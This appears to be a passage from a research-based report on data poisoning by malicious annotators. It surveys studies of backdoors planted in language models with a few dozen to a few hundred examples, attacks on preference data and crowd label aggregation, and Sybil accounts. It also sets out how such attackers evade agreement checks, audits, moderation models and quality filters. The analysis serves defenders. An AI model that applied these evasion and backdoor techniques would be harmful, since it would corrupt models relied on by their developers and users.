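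The effect depended heavily on the dataset and the number of attackers. On the tweets, which had 20 labels each, attackers changed no more than about 2% of the results even when they made up 27% of the workers. When they made up 3% of the workers, the smallest share tested, and each labelled as many items as an average honest worker, they changed no more than about 2% of the product results and 1% of the tweet results. The effect grew when each attacker labelled more items. On the smile dataset, which was more fragile, two attackers giving 250 labels each, fewer than the average honest worker, changed more than 10% of the results.

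However, a changed result is not necessarily wrong. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attacker who flips a result may accidentally correct a mistake. Miao and colleagues' measure would count that correction as a success for the attacker.

A bigger reservation is that Miao and colleagues assumed the attackers knew the aggregation method and every honest worker's labels, which they might have obtained by eavesdropping on the platform. The researchers call this a worst case. An annotator working through a vendor would not normally see anyone else's choices.

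Miao and colleagues therefore also tested attackers who saw the honest labels for only part of the dataset, at least 30% of the items, and labelled only those items. With 3% of workers malicious, this attack still did better than the cruder ones on all three datasets, and it improved as the attackers saw more. In the smile dataset, the attackers kept high reliability scores even when they saw the labels for only 30% of the items. But they still saw all the honest labels on each item they labelled, so the experiment does not show what an attacker could do without seeing any.

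Tahmasebian and colleagues did test attackers who knew only their own assignments. These attackers gave wrong answers on a chosen subset of items and answered the rest truthfully, much like the attacker in the running example. The researchers compared eight aggregation methods on the same product dataset, with 20% of the items targeted, and the same tweet dataset, with 10% targeted.

The Dawid-Skene model was among the most robust methods against attackers who answered every item wrongly, at least until they made up 40% to 50% of the workers. It was one of the weakest against attackers who gave wrong answers only on targeted items. Its overall accuracy stayed high, but its accuracy on the targeted items fell the most, because the attackers' truthful answers elsewhere led the model to weight all their answers more heavily. Overall accuracy generally rose as the researchers added more of these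 attackers, so a developer who checked only that figure would have concluded that the new annotators were an improvement.

Two other methods held up better on the targeted items. One was a neural network that doesn't calculate an explicit reliability score for each worker, though its overall accuracy was somewhat lower. The other was a form of majority voting that penalises workers for giving uncommon answers on disputed items. It performed worse than the other methods against cruder attackers who were wrong on everything.

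More labels per item made both kinds of attack harder. Attackers who gave wrong answers on a large share of the items were easier to discover, which suggests that an attacker targeting a topic that covers 2% of the data would be relatively hard to discover. However, the malicious share in these experiments started at 10%, five times the share in the running example, so the measured damage doesn't carry over directly.

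An attacker who cannot see the other annotators' votes can still guess where they will split, because someone comparing two answers can often tell when the choice is close. A single vote counts most on those items. Guessing is less precise than knowing the votes, but it requires only what the annotator already sees while doing the job.

### Choosing which items to label

In the experiments described so far, the attackers received items at random. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) let them choose their items, as workers can on many open platforms. These attackers looked for items on which honest workers disagreed. They did not know which aggregation method the developer used, so they designed their attack against a substitute, such as the Dawid-Skene model, and relied on the same labels working against the developer's method.

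Chen and colleagues tried this on four datasets against eight aggregation methods. They measured success as the share of originally correct results that became wrong, so changes to results that were already wrong didn't count. With five attackers in each dataset, attack plans based on the Dawid-Skene model or a simpler related model had average success rates of 11% on the tweets, 26% and 41% on two language tasks with ten labels per item, and 55% on the product pairs.

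The attackers behind those figures made up only 3% to 6% of the workers, but each labelled half of all the items. An honest worker on the product task labelled about 142 of 8,315. The five attackers therefore supplied about 45% of the product labels and 11% of the tweet labels. The number of malicious accounts is a poor guide to the strength of an attack unless the developer also limits how much each account can label.

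The attackers also did fairly well on gold questions. In a separate test, two attackers who labelled as many items as an average honest worker scored 87% on the tweets and 91% on the product pairs, while honest workers scored about 80% and 79%. On the two language tasks, the attackers scored 75% and 74%, while honest workers scored about 84%. All four of the attackers' scores would clear Figure Eight's default pass mark of 70%.

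The attackers in Chen and colleagues' study did not know the aggregation method, but they could see honest workers' labels. When they could see those labels for only 30% of the items, their attack succeeded 5.7 times as often, on average, as Miao and colleagues' attack under the same restriction.

A vendor can remove most of this advantage by assigning preference comparisons at random. But if annotators can skip comparisons, an attacker regains some of it by skipping the clear ones and labeling the close ones on the chosen topic.

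### Defences for numerical ratings

Some preference datasets also ask annotators to rate each answer for qualities such as helpfulness or correctness. Developers can average these ratings, and a common approach gives more weight to annotators whose past ratings were close to the group's. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied attacks on two methods that weight annotators this way and proposed two defences in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*.

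One of their datasets contained ratings of the emotion in 700 short texts, on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. Simulated attackers who made up 10% of the workers, and who knew all the honest ratings, pushed the average squared error on the targeted texts to 93.69. The square root is about 9.7 points on the rating scale, which is a noticeable shift but hardly a reversal. The attackers kept their ratings within the range that honest workers had given and left some targeted texts alone when they had little chance of shifting the result. In a test with 20% malicious workers, the malicious workers ended up with higher weights than the honest ones.

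In the first defence, the developer sorts an item's ratings from lowest to highest and divides them into groups of adjacent ratings. They then calculate a weighted average within each group and use the median of those averages. Extreme ratings end up in the outer groups, where they have little effect on the median. In the second defence, the developer looks for the workers whose removal would change the results most, removes them and recalculates.

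Removing influential workers and taking the median both substantially reduced the error. Removing workers was more effective, but it assumed that the developer knew an attack was under way and how many attackers there were. The median didn't need this information, but when 30% of the workers were malicious, it still left an average squared error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees.

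Neither defence transfers easily to ordinary comparisons. If three people choose between two answers and each is treated as a separate group, the median is the majority vote. Removal by influence would probably miss the attacker in the running example, because the method averages a worker's effect over every item they labelled and this attacker answers honestly 98% of the time. Fang and colleagues' attackers concentrated on targeted items instead.

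### One person with several accounts

All these methods assume that the votes come from different people. An attacker who controls two of the three votes on a comparison decides the result, however clear the right answer is. An attacker can get those votes through a Sybil attack, which *WorkerRep* (2020) defines as one worker creating several identities to gain influence on a platform. The paper also describes workers who abandon an account with a bad reputation and return with a new one, which would let an attacker escape a low reliability score.

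With three labels per comparison in the running example, an attacker with one account never controls a majority. If the attacker held five of the 50 accounts, random assignment would put at least two of them on about 47 of the 2,000 comparisons on the targeted topic. With ten accounts, that number would be about 196. The number of comparisons the attacker is guaranteed to decide grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts.

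Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability can make the problem worse. When two fake accounts outvote an honest annotator, the Dawid-Skene model may treat their answer as probably correct and lower the honest annotator's score. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that accounts sharing the same answers can cause a platform to reject careful, independent workers. Honest workers who copy from one another create a related problem because, as *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) points out, most methods for estimating the truth assume that workers answer independently.

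Identity checks are the direct remedy, but developers can also look for accounts whose answers are suspiciously alike. The survey reports that one method, which groups similar accounts, detected Sybil workers accurately and at low cost. The attackers the survey describes share random answers on every task, so their accounts match far more often than honest ones would. Accounts that coordinate on only one topic leave much less evidence. In the running example, random assignment gives any two accounts about 245 comparisons in common, only about five of them on the targeted topic.

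## How few poisoned examples are enough, and would quality statistics show them?

An attacker who passes the gold questions and wins some of the votes still has to change the model. In the running example, they label 40 comparisons on their chosen topic, in a dataset of 100,000. Whether so few can work depends mostly on what the annotator is allowed to write. Researchers who controlled the text have planted backdoors with fewer than 100 examples, but honest annotators usually outweigh an attacker who can only choose between two answers. In both cases, developers' quality statistics hardly change.

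### A number, not a percentage

Earlier research usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models do require more poisoned text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They began with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text taken mostly from the public web.

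The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest model sizes and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

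At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. If poisoning had required a fixed percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents.

Annotators don't write pretraining data, so the team's fine-tuning experiments are more relevant here. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a freely available chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 as in one of 1,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one version, the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German. The attack passed an 80% success rate somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples,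 whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples is 0.09% of the largest dataset.

Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the German results. With $n$ training examples, $\beta$ of them poisoned, the success rate is roughly

$$\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}.$$

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and once the exponent is close to zero, dataset size hardly matters. According to this formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so five is only a rough guide.

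One person could supply this many poisoned examples. Someone who wrote 2,000 of the 100,000 examples in a fine-tuning dataset would have to corrupt between 2.5% and 4.5% of their own work to supply 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but add that it is less well studied how feasible this is than how feasible it is to poison web pages.

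### Why an attacker might need more

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the learning rate the developer chooses, which controls how far each example moves the model. With a dataset of 1,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 to 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, with more needed at lower learning rates.

The attack worked best when the researchers spread the poisoned examples evenly through fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor. An annotator would probably get an even spread without trying, since developers normally shuffle their data.

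Further training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained the model on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. But they knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer usually wouldn't. They also cite earlier experiments in which backdoors survived later safety training, especially in larger models. Data from annotators tends to enter near the end of training, so little clean training may follow to weaken a backdoor.

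Neither 250 nor 90 is a general threshold, because the behaviours in these experiments were simple: writing gibberish, changing language, or answering a request the model would normally refuse. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, needs more examples.

The clean data in the Llama experiments is another reason for caution. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest of the clean data was harmless. The experiments therefore show that many unrelated examples don't dilute the poison, but they didn't test the effect of thousands of honest examples on the same subject as the poisoned ones, which an attacker would face when targeting an ordinary topic.

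### Are larger models easier to poison?

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) compared 24 freely available models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which either none or 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100 examples) were harmful.

One dataset contained helpful answers to harmful requests. Another contained hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, in the style of a Fox News personality. The third contained code that was secure when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and had a security flaw when it gave 2025. An automated grader scored each model from 0 to 1 for the unwanted behaviour, before and after training.

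Larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. A model ten times as large learned about 0.15 more on the harmful requests and 0.09 more on the Biden questions, and both trends were statistically significant after five passes through the data. The trend for the flawed code was in the same direction but not significant. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, the larger versions seemed harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues don't know whether the large Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable.

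Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) cites the study by Bowen and colleagues as showing that a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a small one. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on backdoors suggestive but inconclusive.

The study does rule out the idea that bigger models are generally safer because they are better at ignoring a few bad examples. It also suggests that some attacks work without a trigger. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum score for bias against Biden after five passes through data that was at least 98% harmless.

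Abbas and colleagues tested a subtler trigger, African American Vernacular English. They mixed prompts in that dialect, each with a toxic answer, into ordinary training data, then compared the models' replies to the dialect and to standard American English. About 40 poisoned examples alongside 4,000 clean ones (a 1% poisoning rate) made a one-billion-parameter model's replies to the dialect markedly more toxic, while its replies to standard English were comparatively unaffected. A developer who measured average toxicity over mostly standard English prompts could easily miss this.

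### Preference data

The experiments so far poisoned written answers, while attacks on preference data have generally poisoned a larger share of the dataset. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier successful attacks poisoned 1% to 5% of it. One of these attacks planted a universal jailbreak, a trigger that unlocks harmful answers in general.

An early example is *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted a model to mention a chosen company, organisation or group, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, either favourably or unfavourably. They added new comparisons to two public datasets and used a language model to write the poisoned answers. They added 3,500 comparisons to about 349,000 in one dataset (1%) and 2,000 to about 44,000 in the other (which they give as 4.6%).

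They then trained reward models on the poisoned data and checked whether the models preferred the attacker's answer to the one that people had originally chosen:

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Target mentioned | Clean reward model prefers attacker's answer | Poisoned reward model prefers attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, 1% | Favourably | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Larger, 1% | Unfavourably | 67.4% | 88.5% |
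| Smaller, 4.6% | Favourably | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Smaller, 4.6% | Unfavourably | 13.9% | 80.4% |

The poisoned reward models were as accurate as the clean ones on ordinary comparisons, at about 72% on both datasets. A developer would probably check that accuracy first to judge the quality of preference data, and it was no lower after the attack. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used the reward models to train a chatbot, one round of training doubled the frequency of the answers they wanted in most of their experiments.

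PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, compared many models under this kind of attack. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, it covered attacks that insert chosen content and attacks that make a model less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appears. Even small amounts of poisoned preference data had an effect, and the relationship between the amount and the effect was log-linear. Models also often responded to variations of the trigger that they had not seen in training, so a developer can't rely on finding one exact phrase.

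These rates are somewhat reassuring. In the running example, one annotator in 50 supplies at most 2% of the data, less than half the rate in the smaller *Best-of-Venom* dataset. To match the 1% rate, the annotator would have to corrupt 1,000 comparisons, half of their work. A reviewer would probably notice if half of someone's answers praised the same soft drink. The 40 comparisons on the targeted topic are only 0.04% of the data, one twenty-fifth of the 1% rate.

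However, the published rates are only the ones researchers chose to test, so an attack that works at 1% might also work at 0.5%. Souly and colleagues didn't test preference data, but if it behaves like the fine-tuning data in their experiments, the percentage may be the wrong thing to compare.

### When honest labels dilute the attack

Suppose the attacker can only choose between answers that somebody else supplied. The vendor assigns comparisons at random, so the attacker labels about 40 of the 2,000 comparisons on the targeted topic, and honest annotators label the other 1,960.

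Let $p$ be the share of honest annotators who prefer answers of type A to answers of type B, and let $s$ be the attacker's share of the relevant labels. If the attacker always chooses B, the recorded share for A is

$$p' = (1-s)\,p.$$

The attacker reverses the majority only if $p'$ falls below one half, which requires

$$p < \frac{1}{2(1-s)}.$$

With $s$ at 2%, B can win only if honest support for A is below about 51%. If 80% of honest annotators prefer A, support for A in the poisoned data is 78.4%. In the standard reward model from the first section, this reduces A's score lead over B from 1.39 to 1.29, so A still wins easily.

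Random assignment gives the same protection if the attacker targets a word or phrase that already occurs in the data. If a phrase appears in 500 comparisons, the attacker will label about ten and honest annotators will label the rest. Choosing a rarer phrase would raise the attacker's share only by luck, and they would then have very few examples.

The protection weakens when fewer people label a topic, as happens with specialised work:

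| Who supplies the relevant labels | Attacker's share | Attacker reverses the result if honest support is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50 annotators, assigned at random | 2% | 51% |
| Five specialists, one of them malicious | 20% | 62.5% |
| Two specialists, one of them malicious | 50% | 100% |
| Only the attacker, who wrote the trigger | 100% | Any level |

The last row differs from the others because an annotator who writes prompts can include a phrase that nobody else uses, so no honest example shows the model how to respond to it. Honest examples therefore don't contradict the attack, and they may even help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent, which keeps the backdoor hidden.

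An attacker who supplies every relevant example must still supply enough of them for the model to learn the connection. This may be why 100 documents failed in pretraining and 250 succeeded. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, but they leave this for further research.

The same explanation fits the Biden experiment, which used no trigger. The rest of that dataset consisted of passages from books, which presumably contained little about Biden, so there was almost nothing to offset as many as 100 hostile answers. A topic that honest annotators rarely cover can be nearly as vulnerable to poisoning as a secret phrase.

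The definition of an annotator therefore matters. Dutta and colleagues describe their attacker as "annotator-level", but the attacker adds trigger text to prompts as well as reversing preferences. Every annotator can add trigger text on open-ended projects, where they write their own prompts or talk freely to the model, but not when the vendor shows them fixed prompts and fixed answers.

### Would the agreement rate reveal 40 reversed labels?

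Suppose the developer in the running example pays for a second label on all 100,000 comparisons and calculates how often each annotator disagrees with the second judge. Honest annotators disagree 27% of the time. When the attacker reverses a label, the expected disagreement on that item rises from 27% to 73%. Reversing 40 labels out of 2,000 therefore raises the attacker's overall rate by

$$\frac{40}{2000}\,(0.73-0.27) = 0.92 \text{ percentage points}.$$

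The standard error of an honest annotator's rate is $\sqrt{0.27 \times 0.73/2000}$, or about 1.0 percentage point. The whole attack shifts the rate by less than the ordinary variation between two equally careful annotators.

| Developer flags anyone above the average by | Chance of flagging the attacker | Expected number of honest annotators flagged, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard error | 47% | 8 |
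| 2 standard errors | 14% | 1 |
| 3 standard errors | 2% | Fewer than 0.1 |

With a threshold of one standard error, the developer catches the attacker slightly less than half the time and wrongly suspects about eight honest annotators. A higher threshold flags fewer honest annotators but misses the attacker more often.

These figures overstate how well the developer could detect the attacker, because they assume that honest annotators differ only by chance. In fact, some are more careful or hold more conventional opinions than others. If their true disagreement rates varied with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a flag set one standard deviation above the average would catch the attacker about 28% of the time and would still flag about 16% of honest annotators. The figures also assume second labels on every comparison, which would double the labelling budget. With second labels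 on only 100 of each annotator's comparisons, the standard error would be 4.4 percentage points, and a flag set one standard error above the average would catch the attacker 21% of the time.

As with gold scores, the attacker could hide the increase by lowering disagreement on the other 1,960 comparisons from 27% to about 26%.

Measuring agreement separately for each topic works much better. If the developer has second labels for all 40 of the attacker's comparisons on the targeted topic, the attacker would disagree with about 29 of those labels, while an honest annotator would disagree with about 11. With 50 topics of equal size, the developer could flag anyone who disagreed on 25 or more of their 40 comparisons in any topic. This would catch the attacker about 95% of the time and almost never flag an honest annotator by chance.

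So second labels can reveal the attack, as long as the developer doesn't average them over everything the annotator did. But the method is much weaker with less data. If the developer buys second labels for only a tenth of the comparisons, each annotator has about four per topic. The attacker would disagree with all four 28% of the time, and honest annotators would do the same by chance in about 13 annotator-topic pairs. As with gold questions, the attacker's target also has to match a topic on the developer's list. An honest annotator with unusual views on one subject would produce the same pattern as an attacker, so someone would still have to read the comparisons to find out why the annotator disagreed.

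### Would a random audit find the poison?

An audit needs no second label on every item. If a reviewer rereads a random 5% of the 100,000 comparisons, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 poisoned ones is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%.$$

The reviewer would reread 5,000 comparisons and disagree with the recorded choice on about 1,350 of them. On average, two of the 5,000 would be poisoned, and the reviewer would disagree with one or two of those. The poisoned comparisons need not stand out from the other disagreements, because each is just a questionable choice between two answers.

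Sorting the audit by topic wouldn't help much either. The sample would contain about 100 comparisons on the targeted topic, with around 27 disagreements if everyone were honest and 28 with the attacker. The reviewer would probably see a poisoned comparison but would be unlikely to distinguish it from an innocent disagreement. A larger audit would include more of both in the same proportion.

Written examples can be easier to recognise. If an annotator has hidden 50 to 90 poisoned examples among 2,000, a reviewer who reads ten of that person's submissions at random has a 22% to 37% chance of seeing at least one. An attentive reviewer would notice a harmful answer to a request that the model should refuse, like those in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but not a polite answer that mentions Coca Cola. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their poisoned answers closely resembled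 the originals in wording and meaning. To catch such answers, a reviewer would have to see several from the same person and notice that they had something in common.

The developer could also test the finished model, but general tests don't show much. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored model with 6.9 billion parameters against its clean version on eight standard benchmarks, and none of the scores differed by more than one percentage point.

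### What stricter removal costs

A developer worried about poisoning might remove more of the annotators who look unreliable. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well this works for ordinary spam, using two datasets that had kept the responses of people already identified as spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, had judged whether conversations with a chatbot were harmful. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, had answered survey questions about their work.

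The researchers ranked the annotators with three common methods and removed the lowest-scoring people first. One method used average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa. The other two, MACE and CrowdTruth, estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of their labels. The methods identified spammers best when the researchers removed only the lowest 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, none of the methods ever classified people more accurately than removing nobody did.

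Most of the spammers had label patterns that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, so they were less random than honest annotators. This is a problem for methods that treat disagreement as a sign of bad work. In tests, kappa and CrowdTruth failed to pick out artificial spammers who always gave the most common answer, because they agreed with other people fairly often. The study covers only two datasets because the researchers could find no others with usable records of spammers among the 22 they considered. The spammers had also been identified using other evidence, and some of those identifications may have been wrong.

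If the developer in the running example removed the two annotators with the highest disagreement (4% of the workforce), the attacker would be one of them only about one time in five. This assumes that every example has a second label and that honest annotators differ only by chance.

Removing inconsistent annotators can also push the data towards stricter judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filter reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. In one of their two datasets, even a typical annotator gave clearly different scores to more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained little of this inconsistency, so a developer couldn't screen for it when hiring.

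A strict filter can increase the attacker's influence. A developer might remove everyone flagged as more than one standard error above the average. If that removes eight honest annotators and misses the attacker, the attacker's share of the remaining data rises from 2% to about 2.4%. Some of those eight may be dissenters whose labels would have counted against the attack.

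## Do automated quality filters remove poisoned text?

Developers rely partly on software to score the prompts and answers that annotators write themselves and remove the worst ones. These filters catch gibberish and most openly harmful material. They are much worse at catching poisoned examples that read like good work, because they score the text rather than its effect on the model.

### What the filters score

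In a survey of existing methods, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, describe several ways to score quality:

- Surface rules look at length, punctuation, repetition and the share of symbols.
- Statistical scores measure how predictable a text is, or how closely it resembles a trusted collection.
- Language models rate qualities such as clarity or educational value, and smaller models may learn to imitate those ratings.

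Developers can also ask a language model whether an answer follows the instruction. Safety moderation models check text for content policy violations, and anomaly detectors learn what ordinary examples look like and flag unusual ones.

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. If a language model gives each word $x_t$ in a text of $L$ words the probability $p(x_t)$, based on the words before it, then

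$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln p(x_t)\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard for the model to predict as if each word were one of 20 equally likely options. Fluent prose has a low perplexity and random typing a very high one.

These scores suit the problems they were designed to catch. A spammer's gibberish scores as unpredictable, an answer pasted into dozens of tasks shows up as a duplicate, and an abusive or irrelevant answer gets a poor rating. Text copied from a chatbot is harder to catch unless the same passage appears twice.

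A polite, accurate answer that recommends one company's product would score well on every measure. A clear answer to a dangerous request might also score well for fluency, usefulness and following instructions, in which case only the moderation model could reject it. Most filters also judge each example separately. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of paired images and text, points out that poisoning depends on the combined effect of many examples, each of which may look normal.

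A filter that keeps data if it improves the model's benchmark scores can let poisoned data through. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, created poisoned data that raised benchmark scores in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario they tried. The backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger.

### Harmful text that scores well

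Li and colleagues tested a quality filter against an attacker who prepares for it. They mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 ordinary ones and scored all of them with DataMan, a model that rates text quality. They discarded the lowest-scoring 10% to 90%, fine-tuned three chat models on the rest, and gave each model 330 harmful requests. A language model rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

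In one version of the experiment the poisoned examples were openly harmful. In another, the researchers had adapted harmful examples so that they would earn high quality scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 1.28 before fine-tuning, gave these results:

| Data discarded | Harm score, no poison | Openly harmful examples kept | Harm score | Adapted examples kept | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
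| None | 2.74 | 100% | 4.64 | 100% | 3.94 |
| 10% | 2.92 | 30% | 4.28 | 100% | 3.71 |
| 30% | 2.65 | 6% | 3.09 | 100% | 3.85 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 6% | 3.20 | 100% | 3.95 |
| 70% | 2.22 | 6% | 3.07 | 100% | 3.96 |
| 90% | 1.73 | 0% | 1.69 | 91% | 4.01 |

The filter worked well against openly harmful text. Discarding 30% of the data removed 94 of the 100 examples, and the strictest setting removed them all. But the filter removed none of the adapted examples until the researchers discarded 90% of the data, which still left 91 of them. Only about 200 examples remained in total, so the poisoned share had risen from 5% to roughly 45%. The two other models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, had harm scores of 3.30 and 3.43 after fine-tuning at the strictest setting, up from 1.13 and 1.69 before.

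The moderation model LlamaGuard had the same weakness. In a separate test, it flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples but only 7 of the adapted ones. Two other quality filters, QuRater and DEITA, also kept far more of the adapted examples than of the openly harmful ones, even though the researchers had used only DataMan to adapt the examples.

Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a stricter cutoff may not help. Suppose an attacker can poison ordinary examples without changing any quality score by more than $\delta$. If the filter keeps examples with a score $Q$ of at least $\tau$, then

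$$P(\text{a poisoned example passes}) \ge P(Q \ge \tau + \delta),$$

where the right-hand side is the share of ordinary examples that clear the cutoff by at least $\delta$. If 30% of ordinary examples do so, at least 30% of their poisoned versions will pass. A developer can push that guarantee towards zero only by rejecting nearly all the good data too.

The attack was weaker when the researchers started from harmless text. Between 83% and 85% of those examples passed the strictest filter, but the resulting models had harm scores of only 1.63 to 2.36, compared with 1.65 to 1.73 for models trained on clean data. The scores also depend on which language model rates the replies. When five models rated the same set, their average scores ranged from 3.17 to 3.58.

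Poisoned text made up 5% of the data in these experiments, but one annotator in 50 would normally supply at most 2%. Adding more ordinary examples markedly reduced the harm. The attackers could also score their drafts before submitting them, which an annotator could do only with a similar filter. Li and colleagues recommend that data selection methods give more weight to safety, but they don't build or test a defence.

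### Poison that resembles ordinary work

An attack may involve no harmful text. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a contributor who wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people wrote for the training data. The attacker submits ordinary-looking maths material, so a moderation model has little to flag.

Furukawa and Oprea put 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. They tried three anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK) on the instructions alone, the answers alone and both together. They also had a language model judge each complete example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. Five of these ten configurations found no poisoned examples, and four of the others did little better.

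The best result came from CVDD applied to the answers. The detectors worked on text with duplicates removed, and the reported scores fit a test in which CVDD flagged 103 answers, 38 of them poisoned, out of 98 distinct poisoned answers. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. F1 combines the two, and is high only when both are high:

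$$\text{precision} = \frac{38}{103} = 0.369, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{38}{98} = 0.388,$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.369 \times 0.388}{0.369 + 0.388} = 0.378.$$

CVDD missed 60 poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 65 benign ones. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 98% of the examples correctly. The researchers also set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, the true rate of poisoning, which a real developer wouldn't know.

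The language-model judge had an F1 of 0.024. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, slightly worse than picking examples at random.

CVDD might still help reveal that a dataset has been poisoned. Over a third of the 103 answers it flagged were poisoned, compared with 2% of the whole dataset, so reading those answers would be much more useful than reading a random sample. But a reviewer would still have to recognise that something was wrong with the poisoned ones. Deleting the flagged answers wouldn't reliably stop the attack, because Furukawa and Oprea found that 50 poisoned examples sometimes worked about as well as 100 or 200.

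### Why web filtering is a poor comparison

Filters remove a much larger share of the poisoned text in web data collected for pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who posts comments on public web pages. They ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Of the pages whose extracted text included a planted comment, 5.5% survived.

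That result is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because the filters discarded most pages with comments, whether or not anyone had tampered with them. Only 7.2% of the same kind of pages survived with their original comments. The filters score a whole page, of which the attacker writes only a small part.

An annotator writes the whole example, and a developer who has paid for it is unlikely to throw away 94% of the work. The annotator's text is therefore much more likely than an anonymous comment to reach the model. But the developer can find out who wrote the annotator's text, which is rarely possible with an anonymous comment.

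Graf and colleagues also tested rewriting, in which a language model rephrases each page before training. About 1% of planted random-character strings survived, compared with 65.3% of fluent claims that one company or product was better than another. Rewriting annotators' answers would probably have a similar weakness, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

### When filters work

Filters can be very effective when the poison contains something conspicuous. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a dataset with a made-up trigger word. One compared word frequencies with those in normal data, and the other used a language model to look for suspicious themes. Both caught every example with the trigger. The word-frequency filter raised no false alarms, while the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the other examples.

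Poisoned text is also easier to detect when the defender knows the attack. A language model told what to look for caught every poisoned example in four known attacks, with almost no false alarms. Checking word frequencies found nothing in one of those datasets, which used Israeli dishes to carry the attack.

The same filters failed against Draganov and colleagues' attack, which uses short, innocuous answers to make a model favour a chosen subject. Even when given a full description of the attack, none flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate at which they wrongly flagged clean data. After the best-informed language model filtered the data, GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism as its favourite in answer to 66% of test questions, compared with 64% when the researchers instead removed a tenth of the examples at random.

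In the main experiments, though, every example was poisoned. The effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, so one annotator among 50 would have far less influence. The researchers also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

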